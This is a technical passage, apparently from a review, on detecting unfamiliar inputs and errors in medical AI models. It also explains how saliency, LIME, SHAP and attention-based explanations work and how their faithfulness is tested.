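Detectors ranked differently on these medical images than on everyday photographs. Scores based on features did best here, while scores based on probabilities or logits do best on ImageNet. ViM came closest to doing well on both, with an AUROC of 0.72 on ImageNet and an average of 0.81 on the middle grade of medical mismatch. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images form tighter clusters because they vary less and fall into fewer classes. Pixel intensity had a standard deviation of about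 0.15 in two of their datasets and 0.23 in ImageNet. They leave the explanation open, but a vendor clearly can't use a general leaderboard to choose a detector for medical images.

A version of the Mahalanobis distance that combines distances from every layer of the network had the best average in the comparison, 0.96. Gutbrod and colleagues call this result potentially misleading. Early layers respond to edges and colours, which change with the scanner and the stain. The detector was nearly perfect when the tumour type, species and scanner all changed together, but much weaker when only the tumour type changed. It would suit a hospital that wants to know when its scanner has changed, but not one that worries about unfamiliar tumours on its existing scanner. Its layer weights were also fitted using examples that included unfamiliar images. Gutbrod and colleagues tuned other detectors on such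 images too, but a hospital facing a truly new kind of input would have no such examples.

In a later test, a post-hoc normalizing flow outperformed ViM, and scores again varied with the images. On a collection of clinically relevant shifts, the flow had an AUROC of 0.846 and ViM had 0.807. On MedMNIST, a public set of small, standardised medical images, the flow had 0.938 and ViM had 0.881.

### Unseen diseases, descriptions and populations

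Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan used chest CT to test their detector on unseen diseases in a familiar part of the body. The familiar data were 140 scans of patients with lung cancer. The unfamiliar chest scans came from 1,225 patients with pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung, and 120 patients without COVID-19. They also tested it on 489 scans of kidney cancer and 82 of healthy abdomens. The AUROC was above 0.935 for the unfamiliar chest scans and above 0.99 for the kidney cancer and healthy abdomen scans.

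These results are strong, and such detection is needed because the tumour-outlining model marked at least one region as tumour on almost 90% of the unfamiliar scans. But this detector trains on known outliers, in this case other patients' scans from the same unfamiliar collections. The results therefore show how well a hospital can detect problems it has already anticipated. They are not comparable with the figures in the table, where most detectors never trained on an unfamiliar image.

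Medical vision-language models learn from images paired with text, and they classify an image by comparing it with written descriptions of each disease. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (Ju, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested seven of these models in three areas of medicine. The unfamiliar images showed other conditions, had a different quality or modality, or were everyday photographs from ImageNet. No detection method was best in every test. Descriptions that also named the organ, modality and type of lesion helped most when the quality or modality had changed, but they sometimes made the everyday photographs harder to detect. So for these models, too, the images least like the training data are not reliably the easiest to detect. In their published reply to reviewers, Ju and colleagues attributed the difficulty with photographs to the models'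 specialised training, which leaves them less able to recognise natural images as foreign.

A change in the patient population may show only across many images. In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, researchers simulated such changes in retinal photographs and tested batches of 10 to 500 images. In their best method, they trained a second classifier to distinguish the original images from the new ones. If that classifier does better than chance on images it has not seen, the two groups must differ. The method detected changes in patients' sex, other illnesses and image quality, among others. A hospital can use it to learn that its patients have changed, but not to identify which patients' results to doubt.

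### Tissue slides

A pathologist who wants a model to name the subtype of a lung cancer may mistakenly submit a slide of normal lung from beside the tumour. This mismatch is ordinary but hard to detect. In *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system called TRUECAM partly for this situation. It wraps around a classifier that separates the two main subtypes of non-small-cell lung cancer. A slide is too large to process whole, so the classifier scores it in small tiles. The familiar data were slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public American collection, and the unfamiliar data were 218 slides of normal tissue from the same project.

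Zhang and colleagues compared two scores. The first is 1 minus the average of the highest class probability across tiles. The second is the average uncertainty estimate from an added layer, which is designed to give higher uncertainty for tiles farther from the training data. The probability score did better, with an AUROC of 0.960 against 0.910.

Replacing the classifier's feature extractor with existing large networks trained on many kinds of tissue image reversed the ranking of the two scores. With one of these networks, UNI, the uncertainty score reached 0.983 and the probability score 0.967. With another, CONCH, they reached 0.993 and 0.854. Which score works better therefore depends on the feature extractor, even within one task and against the same 218 slides.

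Even with an AUROC of 0.960, the system could raise many false alarms in a laboratory. To catch 98.0% of the normal slides, it also had to flag 13.1% of the cancer slides. If one slide in fifty were normal tissue, about 13 of every 15 alarms would be false.

### Patient records and molecular data

Fewer tests have used patient records, and their results look less encouraging. Azizmalayeri benchmarked existing detectors on tabular medical data under several kinds of shift and found that they caught obvious cases but did poorly on subtle ones. Subtle shifts can still matter, because hospitals judge intensive care units partly by comparing the number of deaths with the number a model predicted. If the model's predictions are poor for unfamiliar patients, a unit that treats many of them may look better or worse than it is. The thesis therefore also proposes separating out the shifted patients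 when validating a model at a new site, since otherwise a drop in accuracy could come from either the model or a different mix of patients.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications* (Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues) proposes a series of tests for choosing a detector for a particular dataset, rather than recommending one detector for all health records. It illustrates the tests on electronic health records. Choosing a detector for each dataset is sensible for images too, because detector rankings shift between image datasets.

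Some of the highest figures come from molecular data. DNA methylation is a pattern of chemical tags on DNA that differs between types of tumour, and laboratories already use classifiers of these patterns to support diagnosis. In *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection*, Alom, Tran and colleagues (2026) trained one classifier on 65 classes of sarcoma, a cancer of bone and soft tissue, and another on 91 classes of brain tumour. They then used each set of tumours as unfamiliar samples for the classifier trained on the other. Their preferred detector represents each known class by a single direction in the feature space and flags samples whose features point elsewhere. Its AUROC was 0.976 when sarcomas were the familiar data and 0.957 when brain tumours were. Nearest neighbours did almost as well, at 0.974 and 0.951. The paper's comparison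 with the Mahalanobis distance is hard to use because it reports that method's sarcoma result as 0.61 in the text and 0.91 in a table.

The sarcoma samples came from one generation of laboratory array and the brain tumours from an older one, so a detector could score well just by recognising the array. Alom and colleagues also tested 33 clinical samples of tumours outside the training data, 27 of which came from the same kind of array as the sarcomas. The AUROC on those 27 was still 0.973, which is some evidence that the detector was not just recognising the array.

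The classifier gave a confidence above 0.9 to 14 of the 33 clinical samples, even though the right answer was not among its classes. A laboratory that relied on confidence would have accepted those results, so such a detector could add a useful check. However, the researchers selected the 33 samples because a classifier in clinical use had failed on them, so 14 in 33 is not the rate to expect among unfamiliar tumours in general.

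### Does an alarm find wrong predictions?

Suppose 50 of 1,000 cases are unfamiliar, and a model is wrong on 40% of those and 10% of the rest. It makes 20 errors on unfamiliar cases and 95 on familiar ones. A flawless out-of-distribution (OOD) detector would flag the 50 unfamiliar cases and catch 20 of the 115 errors.

Detecting unfamiliar cases is more beneficial when none of the model's options is right, because every correct alarm then stops an error. Normal lung tissue, for example, belongs to neither cancer subtype, so any subtype the model names is wrong. TRUECAM can return both subtypes when it is unsure, and it is designed so that its output contains the right one for at least 95% of patients. When Zhang and colleagues mixed in an equal number of normal slides, this share fell to 47.7%, about half of 95%, as expected if half the slides have no right answer. Removing the slides that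 the detector flagged raised it to 93.1%. The methylation samples are similar, because the model can't correctly label a brain tumour that isn't on its list of sarcomas.

A scan from a new hospital usually has a right answer, and the model may still find it. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) used the Dice score to evaluate models that outline organs and tumours. The score is 0 when an outline misses the target entirely and 1 when it matches the target. The median was about 0.9 on scans similar to the training data, but the models still failed on some of these scans of kidney tumours and COVID-19. They also outlined some scans well from datasets that differed from the training data.

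The model's own confidence has been hard to beat for detecting errors. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt et al., 2022) compared nine confidence scores on six medical imaging datasets, using only familiar images, and none of the advanced methods consistently outperformed the maximum class probability. It also notes that a method that improves out-of-distribution detection does not necessarily find more errors. The later *Evidential Uncertainty in Blood-Smear Image Classification* likewise found that the ordinary softmax probability had the highest AUROC for detecting errors on clean images. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reviews earlier evaluations and also concludes that elaborate scores do not consistently beat softmax confidence. It notes that the Mahalanobis distance is aimed more at detecting unfamiliar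 inputs than errors.

This is a problem for anyone who hoped to use one detector for both unfamiliar inputs and errors. On the images that Gutbrod and colleagues tested, the maximum probability was among the weaker ways to recognise unfamiliar inputs, yet it is hard to beat at finding errors. The experiment with rulers and ultrasound annotations described earlier found the same reversal within a single model.

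One result that seems to point the other way supports using the classifier's confidence at least as much as it supports OOD detection. Zhang and colleagues tested their classifier on a second collection of lung cancer slides, and accuracy improved when they set aside the slides with the most unusual scores. But the score they used for that model was based on class probabilities, so the slides they set aside were those on which the classifier was least confident.

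*Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (2023) compared confidence scores on shifted images from four datasets. The researchers added blur, noise and distortion, changed the brightness, and withheld whole clinical sites or lesion subtypes from training. No confidence score reliably prevented silent failures. *Avoiding Catastrophic Referral Failures In Medical Images Under Domain Shift* tested models for diabetic eye disease that were supposed to refer images when their predictions were uncertain. They failed to do this on shifted images, as did Bayesian networks, which are designed to represent uncertainty.

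### Confident failures on liver tumours

Models trained on the same patients can fail in very different ways. In *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, Kutlu, Çolak and Akbulut (2026) trained three models to outline liver tumours on CT scans of 103 patients. One was a convolutional network, one was a state-space model, which processes the scan as a long sequence, and one was a transformer, which learns to relate distant parts of the scan to each other. They then tested all three on 133 patients from two outside collections.

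When a model's output did not overlap with the tumour at all, Kutlu and colleagues recorded the highest tumour probability the model had assigned anywhere in the scan. The average was between 0.41 and 0.46 for the convolutional and state-space models, and between 0.977 and 0.981 for the transformer. A doctor who checked only for low maximum probabilities would have found many of the convolutional and state-space models' failures but almost none of the transformer's.

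The contrast is partly a result of how the measure is defined. The models mark a point as tumour when its probability passes 0.5, so a scan with no point above 0.5 gets an empty outline. On the larger outside collection, the convolutional model left 22 of 118 scans empty. The transformer left none empty, but in 26 scans it marked only areas outside the tumour, including the spleen in one scan.

Kutlu and colleagues also ranked the scans by confidence, this time using the mean probability within the outline, and withheld the lowest. Withholding 30% of scans cut the convolutional model's rate of complete failure from 28.8% to 7.2%, and withholding half cut it to zero. The transformer improved far less. Its mean Dice score was 0.39 on the half of the scans with the highest confidence, compared with 0.63 for the convolutional model.

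Of the 35 scans withheld at the 30% level, 22 were the ones with empty outlines. Every patient in the test had a liver tumour, so an empty outline was always wrong. In a clinic that also scans healthy livers, an empty outline will often be right, and sending all of them to a radiologist would create much more work than these figures suggest. Confidence was also useful beyond catching empty outlines, since the results kept improving after those scans had been withheld.

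This transformer's overconfidence may not apply to transformers in general, because the model was trained differently from the convolutional model and was also the least accurate on familiar scans. It was still overconfident when Kutlu and colleagues started it from weights pretrained on 5,050 CT scans, although they tried this in only one of their five training runs.

The models failed because small tumours were rare in the training data. Cases with a total tumour volume under 5 millilitres made up 1.9% of the training set and 31.4% of the larger outside collection, and all three models failed on most of them. A rule that flags small tumours depends on the tumour's size, which the model can't measure if it has missed the tumour. Kutlu and colleagues found that ranking scans by predicted tumour size matched the quality of the outlines less well than ranking them by confidence.

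### What a confidence threshold costs

A confidence threshold that works at one site may not work at another. Kutlu and colleagues chose thresholds that kept 70% or 50% of scans in the smaller outside collection and applied them unchanged to the larger one. For the convolutional and state-space models, the thresholds kept 8 to 13 percentage points more scans than intended, and the retained outlines were still much better than average. For the transformer, the threshold meant to keep 70% of scans kept only 40.7%.

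Even with a threshold that suits the site, people may have to review a large share of the images themselves. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* reports on a model that looks for disease in images of the digestive tract. On shifted images its sensitivity was 0.417, so it missed more than half of the abnormal cases, though it correctly identified 87.4% of the normal ones. The mean of these two rates is 0.646. Keeping only the quarter of images on which the model was most confident raised the mean to 0.798. Somebody would have to read the other three quarters, and the model would still make a fair number of mistakes on the images it kept.

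Recalibrating the model on a set of shifted images cut the average gap between predicted and observed probabilities from 0.172 to 0.036 but left the AUROC at 0.723. The method, temperature scaling, divides every logit by the same number. That improves calibration, but in a two-class model it doesn't change the order of the cases, so the same errors stay near the top of the ranking.

Information that the probabilities lack can change the order of cases. Researchers often use the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) to summarise how well a score orders cases. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) defines AURC as the failure rate among the highest-scoring cases, averaged over every possible number of cases kept, so lower is better. If a model makes 2 errors in 10 cases, the AURC is 0.03 when the errors have the two lowest scores and 0.49 when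 they have the two highest.

*Liver cancer segmentator* describes a model that outlines colon cancer that has spread to the liver. It uses a version of the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) in which the risk is 1 minus the Dice score. With the model's confidence alone, the AURC was 16.6. Adjusting the confidence for CT slice thickness reduced it to 13.3, and also adjusting for tumour size reduced it to 10.5. Slice thickness is recorded in the scan's file, so it is available before the model runs.

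## How are explanations produced, and what makes one faithful?

An explanation method gives each part of the input an attribution, a number for how much that part influenced the output, so it might expose a shortcut that an OOD detector misses. But each method defines influence differently.

| Method | Question behind it | Choices that alter the result |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | How much would the score move if this pixel changed slightly? | Which score; whether to keep the sign |
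| Integrated gradients | How much of the difference from a blank image came through this pixel? | The blank image |
| Grad-CAM | Which areas of a late layer hold evidence for this class? | The layer; what to do with negative evidence |
| LIME | How does the output change when this region or word disappears? | How to cut up the input; what to put in the gap |
| SHAP | How does this patient's value move the prediction away from the average? | The comparison patients; how to treat correlated variables |
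| Attention map | Where did this layer draw information from? | The layer; how to combine its parallel sets of weights |
| Attention rollout | Where did all the layers together draw information from? | The same combination; how much each position keeps of itself |

### Gradients

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from the fact that a linear model is easy to explain, because the size of each pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network isn't linear, but close to one particular image *I*₀ a linear function approximates it:

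*S*(*I*) ≈ *w*ᵀ*I* + *b*, where *w* = ∂*S*/∂*I* at *I*₀

Here *S* is the class score. The saliency map shows the absolute value of *w* at each pixel, so it marks the pixels where a small change would move the score most. It doesn't show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score.

A gradient measures how the output responds to a small change in the input, so it can miss a feature that the output depends on. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example *f*(*x*) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*), which rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, even though changing *x* to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Similarly, a pneumonia model whose output has levelled off near 100% could have almost no gradient over the shadow that produced that output.

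Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input *x*′ to the actual input *x*:

IGᵢ(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ d*α*

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the attribution is their product, 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the attributions sum to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′), a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line, usually 20 to 300, and developers can check the total attribution against *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′).

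The usual baseline for images is a black picture, so the factor (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) is zero for any black pixel, and that pixel gets no attribution whatever the model does with it. This matters on a chest X-ray, where air looks dark and a radiologist looks for the air around a collapsed lung. A black baseline also favours bright areas. If a model simply averaged the brightness of the whole film, it would weight every pixel equally, yet its map would look like the film itself, with a white patch of pneumonia standing out. The reader would wrongly conclude that the model had focused on the pneumonia, even though the attributions were calculated correctly.

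### A class activation map by hand

A convolutional network's last layers consist of channels, small grids of numbers that record where in the image a learned pattern occurs. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) introduced class activation maps for networks with a simple final step. The network averages each channel over its grid, multiplies the averages by class weights *w*ₖ, and adds a bias *b* to get the score *z*. The map skips the averaging and computes the weighted sum separately in each cell:

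*M*(cell) = Σₖ *w*ₖ *A*ₖ(cell)

Take a 2 by 2 grid with two channels, weights of 1 and −0.5, and a bias of 0.1.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Channel 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Class activation map | 4 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Positive part only | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both channels average 1, so the score is 1 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 = 0.6. The four cells of the map sum to 2, which is 4 × (0.6 − 0.1). The same identity holds for any grid of height *H* and width *W*:

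Σ *M* = *HW*(*z* − *b*)

Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, extends the idea to convolutional networks with other final steps. It replaces the class weight with the average gradient of the class score *y* over the channel's *Z* cells, then sets negative values to zero:

*α*ₖ = (1/*Z*) Σᵢⱼ ∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ(*i*,*j*), map = max(0, Σₖ *α*ₖ*A*ₖ)

In the worked example, the gradient is the same in every cell of a channel, so Grad-CAM produces the bottom row of the table, apart from a constant factor that disappears when software scales the colours. The heatmap shows the 4 but leaves out the evidence against the finding. Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative values because those areas probably belong to other classes, and the maps located objects less well when negative values were included. That makes sense for a photograph of a cat and a dog, but on a medical image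 the negative evidence may be the reason to doubt the finding. If the two 2s in channel 2 became 10s, the score would fall to −1.4 and the probability from about 65% to 20%, but the Grad-CAM heatmap would not change.

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* also points out that, because of the identity, the class activation map in networks of this kind distributes the score over the image and is not an independent measurement of the decision. A high probability and a strong hot spot come from the same channels and weights, so the second doesn't confirm the first, though a radiologist may feel that it does. The map does add the location of the evidence. The vision transformer in the same study has no averaging step, so the identity doesn't apply to it.

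The location is also coarse. That study's convolutional network reduces a 320-pixel film to a 10 by 10 grid, so each cell covers a square 32 pixels wide. The smooth outline on the screen comes from enlarging this grid. Each cell also responds to parts of the image outside its own square.

Averaging the gradient can lose information too. If a channel's gradient is +1 in one cell, −1 in another and 0 elsewhere, the average is zero, so the channel contributes nothing to the Grad-CAM map. A variant called HiResCAM avoids this by multiplying each cell by its own gradient. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) includes both methods in a comparison on breast MRI.

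### Removing parts of the input

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) treats the model as a sealed box. In *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the procedure for an image begins by dividing it into patches of similar pixels. The software greys out random sets of patches, runs the model on each altered copy, and records the outputs. It then fits a linear model *g* to predict the output from which patches were present, by minimising

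Σ *π*(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))²

where *z* is an altered copy, *z*′ lists its patches as 1 (present) or 0 (grey), and *π*(*z*) = exp(−*D*²/*σ*²) gives less weight to copies at a greater distance *D* from the original. The weights of *g* are the attributions. For a patient record the parts could be symptoms. In the paper's illustration, sneezing and headache count towards a prediction of flu and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

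Whoever runs LIME on an image has to choose what fills the regions it removes. Ribeiro and colleagues used grey, while the chest X-ray study used zeros. An X-ray with rectangular or ragged holes is unlike anything in the training data, so LIME's explanation depends partly on how the model behaves on OOD inputs.

The width *σ* and the random draws also affect the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues call their method fairly robust to sampling noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) finds that sampling is one of the sources of uncertainty in it that users should not overlook. The meaning of the weights also depends on whether a developer fits *g* to probabilities or to logits, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out. A patch that adds 1 to the logit raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but raises a probability of 98.2% only to 99.3%.

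Some influences on a prediction can't be traced to particular patches of the image. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", a label that no set of patches can explain. The shortcuts in image sharpness and contrast described earlier, in public COVID-19 X-rays, pose the same problem. LIME can also fail if the model is strongly non-linear even near the image in question. The linear fit will then be poor, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit and showing it to the user.

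### Comparing a patient with other patients

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from the model's average prediction, reveal the patient's variables one at a time, and note how far each moves the expected output. Because the order can matter, the attribution averages over all orders:

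*φ*ᵢ = Σ_S [|*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*!] · [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

*M* is the number of variables, *S* runs over every set of variables that excludes *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the expected output when only the variables in *S* are known. The attributions add up to the difference between this patient's prediction and the average prediction.

For a linear model with independent variables, the formula simplifies to *φ*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − average of *x*ᵢ). Suppose a risk score rises by 0.05 for each year of age. For a 70-year-old patient, age contributes +1.0 if the comparison patients average 50, and +0.1 if they come from an intensive care unit where the average is 68. Both numbers are correct, but a doctor can't interpret either without knowing the comparison group.

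When variables are correlated, the software must also either account for the correlation in *v*(*S*) or treat the variables as independent. Suppose two blood tests always have the same value, with an average of 0, and the model's output is the value of the first test alone. For a patient whose value is 2, accounting for the correlation gives each test an attribution of 1, even though the model never uses the second, because the first test's value can be inferred from the second's. Treating the tests as independent gives attributions of 2 and 0, which describe the model correctly, but the software then has to run the model with different values for the two tests, which never occur in a real patient.

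Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three desirable properties. The attributions account for the full output, an absent variable gets zero, and a variable's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the variable contributes at least as much as before. The proof takes *v* as given, so it doesn't settle either of the choices above. Lundberg and Lee also found a weighting that makes LIME's regression return Shapley values, unlike LIME's own weighting. An exact calculation uses every combination of variables, about a billion for 30 variables, so most software uses a sample of combinations.

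Two respectable methods can also disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model whose output is the smaller of two variables, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first variable because it is the smaller one along the whole straight line from baseline to input. Shapley values give each variable half because they average over both orders of changing the variables from baseline to input, and whichever changes second raises the output from 0 to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer integrated gradients, their own method, on other grounds but concede that choosing between the two answers seems somewhat subjective.

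### Attention maps and attention rollout

A transformer divides its input into tokens, which are pieces of words or patches of an image. At each layer, every position receives a weighted mixture of information from the others, and an attention map displays those weights. After a few layers, though, each position already holds a mixture, so a high weight on a position in the last layer may not reflect information from the patch that started there.

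Attention rollout traces the mixing back to the input. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average the attention weights of each layer into one matrix *W*ₗ and add the identity matrix *I*, because each position also keeps a copy of itself. They then multiply the layers together:

*A*ₗ = 0.5*W*ₗ + 0.5*I*, rollout = *A*_L ⋯ *A*₂*A*₁

Suppose position 1 attends only to position 2 in the first layer and only to itself in the second. The second layer's attention map gives position 1 all the weight. Rollout gives half the weight to each of positions 1 and 2, because position 1 already contains information from position 2 after the first layer.

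Abnar and Zuidema tested this on a small model that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn and ranked the words by how much this changed the prediction. In the last layer, the rank correlation with this effect was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. Rollout had almost no advantage on a larger model that judges sentiment, where its correlation with input gradients was 0.13, compared with 0.09 for raw attention.

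The weights show how much of each position enters the mixture, but not what the later layers do with it. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore warns that "influence" in this setting means only what the rollout matrix encodes, not the exact path of the model's internal values. Poolpol and colleagues note that neither kind of map is specific to a class. A breast MRI classifier would therefore produce the same attention map for "benign" as for "malignant".

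### Written rationales

A language model that flags a patient's record can also write a paragraph explaining why. This explanation differs from those above because the model generates it like any other text, by predicting likely words. No step computes how much each part of the record influenced the answer, so the paragraph could cite a raised lactate level even if the answer would have been the same without it.

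*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) discusses a related design in which a separate component learns to write explanations from human examples. Training rewards text that resembles what people write, so the explanations tend to sound right but may not be true of the model. Writing the rationale before the answer doesn't solve this problem, because the answer can then depend on the rationale but doesn't have to. Rationales have one advantage over heatmaps, which is that they can make specific claims that people can check, such as "the absence of fever lowered the risk".

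### Faithful, plausible, localised, stable

A faithful explanation reflects what drove the model, while a plausible one convinces people. Jacovi and Goldberg draw the same distinction and argue that human judgement should not be used to measure faithfulness, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. A radiologist's approval of a heatmap therefore shows only that the heatmap is plausible.

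An explanation's usefulness is not evidence of its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because they would learn to distrust the model when punctuation is highlighted, but none of the highlights would accurately describe how the model reached its prediction.

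Localisation measures how well a map matches the region that experts marked as abnormal. It doesn't measure faithfulness, which depends on how well the map reflects the model. Stability means that similar inputs with similar outputs get similar explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg list instability as one sign that a method is unfaithful, assuming that a model's reasoning is similar for similar cases. Stability is only weak evidence of faithfulness, because a map that always highlighted the centre of the image would be perfectly stable.

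In the pneumonia example, the map of the metal token is faithful but implausible, and it also has poor localisation. A developer who scored explanation methods by localisation would give a low score to the method that produced this map, even though the map exposes the model's fault.

The opposite case, a map that highlights a lesion the model did not use, is easy to construct with attention. Suppose a transformer assigns an attention weight of 0.9 to the patch with the lesion and 0.1 to the patch with the token. To produce the score, it multiplies each weight by the patch's content and adds the results. If the content has a value of 0 for the lesion patch and 5 for the token patch, the score is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, all of it from the token. The attention map still puts 90% of its colour on the lesion, so it has excellent localisation and looks plausible. Poolpol and colleagues add that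 a heatmap can overlap a lesion merely because of the image's structure, the preprocessing or the network's design.

The attention weights in this example are accurate, but the claim that they show importance is false. *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2025) builds a framework for biomedicine on this difference. In the framework, the numbers that come out of the model are evidence, and the meaning people give them is an interpretation. Only the interpretation can be faithful or unfaithful. This distinction also explains how integrated gradients and Shapley values could disagree when both calculations were correct. The mistake would be to read either as *the* reason for the output.

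Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it leaves something out, and Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a determined critic can always find an input where the explanation does not match the model. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task and type of input. That question is more useful to a hospital, which needs to trust one product's maps on its own patients.

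### Models that are interpretable by design

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2018 that designers should build interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. For example, a risk score might add points for age, blood pressure and two blood tests. That sum is both the model and its explanation, so the explanation is always faithful.

A concept bottleneck model tries to extract a few meaningful variables from an image. One network estimates concepts that a radiologist would recognise, such as consolidation (lung filled with fluid instead of air) or an enlarged heart. A second, simpler step computes the diagnosis from those estimates alone. A doctor who disagrees with an estimate, such as a 90% probability of consolidation, can correct it and see whether the diagnosis changes.

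Redesigning a network can reduce its accuracy. In the comparison by Selvaraju and colleagues, which used everyday photographs, the version rebuilt for class activation maps had a classification error of 33.4%, compared with 30.4% for the original. This result comes from a single network from a decade ago, so it is weak evidence of how much accuracy a hospital would lose today.

Jacovi and Goldberg raise a more basic objection, that a claim of inherent interpretability needs the same tests as any other claim. Researchers once called attention inherently interpretable, and later work cast doubt on that. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a linear model with hundreds of significant weights is too large for anyone to take in. Rizzo and colleagues reject the sharp division between interpretable models and others, and place all models on a scale from easier to harder to explain.

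A concept bottleneck can give a misleading explanation even though its diagnosis depends only on the stated concepts. Suppose the first network gives films with consolidation a value of 0.80 if they come from one hospital and 0.90 if they come from another, and the second step makes a positive call above 0.85. Consolidation is the only concept involved, but the hospital determines which of these patients get a positive call. Forcing each concept to be a plain yes or no would stop the values from carrying this extra information, but the first network, which is as opaque as any other, could still mark consolidation as present because of the metal token.

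## How is faithfulness tested?

Nobody has a correct heatmap to compare others with, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. They change the model, the input or the training data in a way that should affect the explanation or the output, then check whether it does.

### Scrambling the model

If destroying what a model has learned doesn't change its heatmap, the heatmap can't reflect that learning. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) presents two tests based on this idea.

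The first test replaces the model's weights with random numbers, starting at the last layer and working back to the first. After each stage, the software recomputes the map for the same image and measures how similar it is to the original map. Input gradients and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed. Guided backpropagation failed, because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. This method is a variant of the input gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, which makes cleaner pictures. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp transitions in a picture without using a model.

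For integrated gradients, similarity to the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but only when the comparison kept the signs of the attributions. When signs were ignored, the maps stayed similar, and the outline of a bird remained visible in one example. This happens because the black baseline favours bright pixels. If two pixels have brightness 1 and 10, and their gradients are random numbers between −1 and 1, the brighter pixel gets the larger attribution in magnitude about 95% of the time. A model with random weights can therefore still produce a map that looks like the X-ray.

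In the second test, the developer shuffles the diagnoses among the training images at random and trains a new network until it has memorised them. If the new network's maps match those of the properly trained network, the maps explain nothing about the relation between a scan and its diagnosis. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) calls this test extremely time-consuming, because a network takes a long time to learn shuffled labels and needs its own training settings.

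Later work found that both passing and failing the first test can be misleading. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a method can fail because of the task. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object, so a map may rightly highlight it for both a trained network and a random one. On tasks designed so that the two networks should respond to different things, guided backpropagation passed.

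Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, add that a network keeps some of its function when only some of its layers are randomized. If the intact early layers ignore a smooth background, later layers cannot respond to it either, so a faithful map should leave it blank both before and after the later layers are randomized. In one network with skip connections, which carry values past layers, the class scores stayed clearly correlated with the originals after a layer was randomized.

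A method can also pass the scrambling test without reflecting the model. One that ignored the model and drew fresh random dots each time would produce very dissimilar maps and get an excellent score. Binder and colleagues show this mathematically for a common similarity measure, and the effect favours input gradients, which tend to be noisy. When they hid parts of the image instead, guided backpropagation clearly outperformed both input gradients and integrated gradients. Scrambling is therefore useful for catching methods that ignore the model, but it can't rank the others. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) also found, in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, that its results on images don't transfer directly to text.

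### Hiding what the map highlights

A deletion test changes the image rather than the model. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) propose hiding pixels in steps, from most to least important according to the map, and running the model after each step. Plotting the output against the share of the image hidden gives a deletion curve. If the map is faithful, the output should fall early, so a small area under the curve is good. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and adds the most important pixels first, so a large area under its curve is good.

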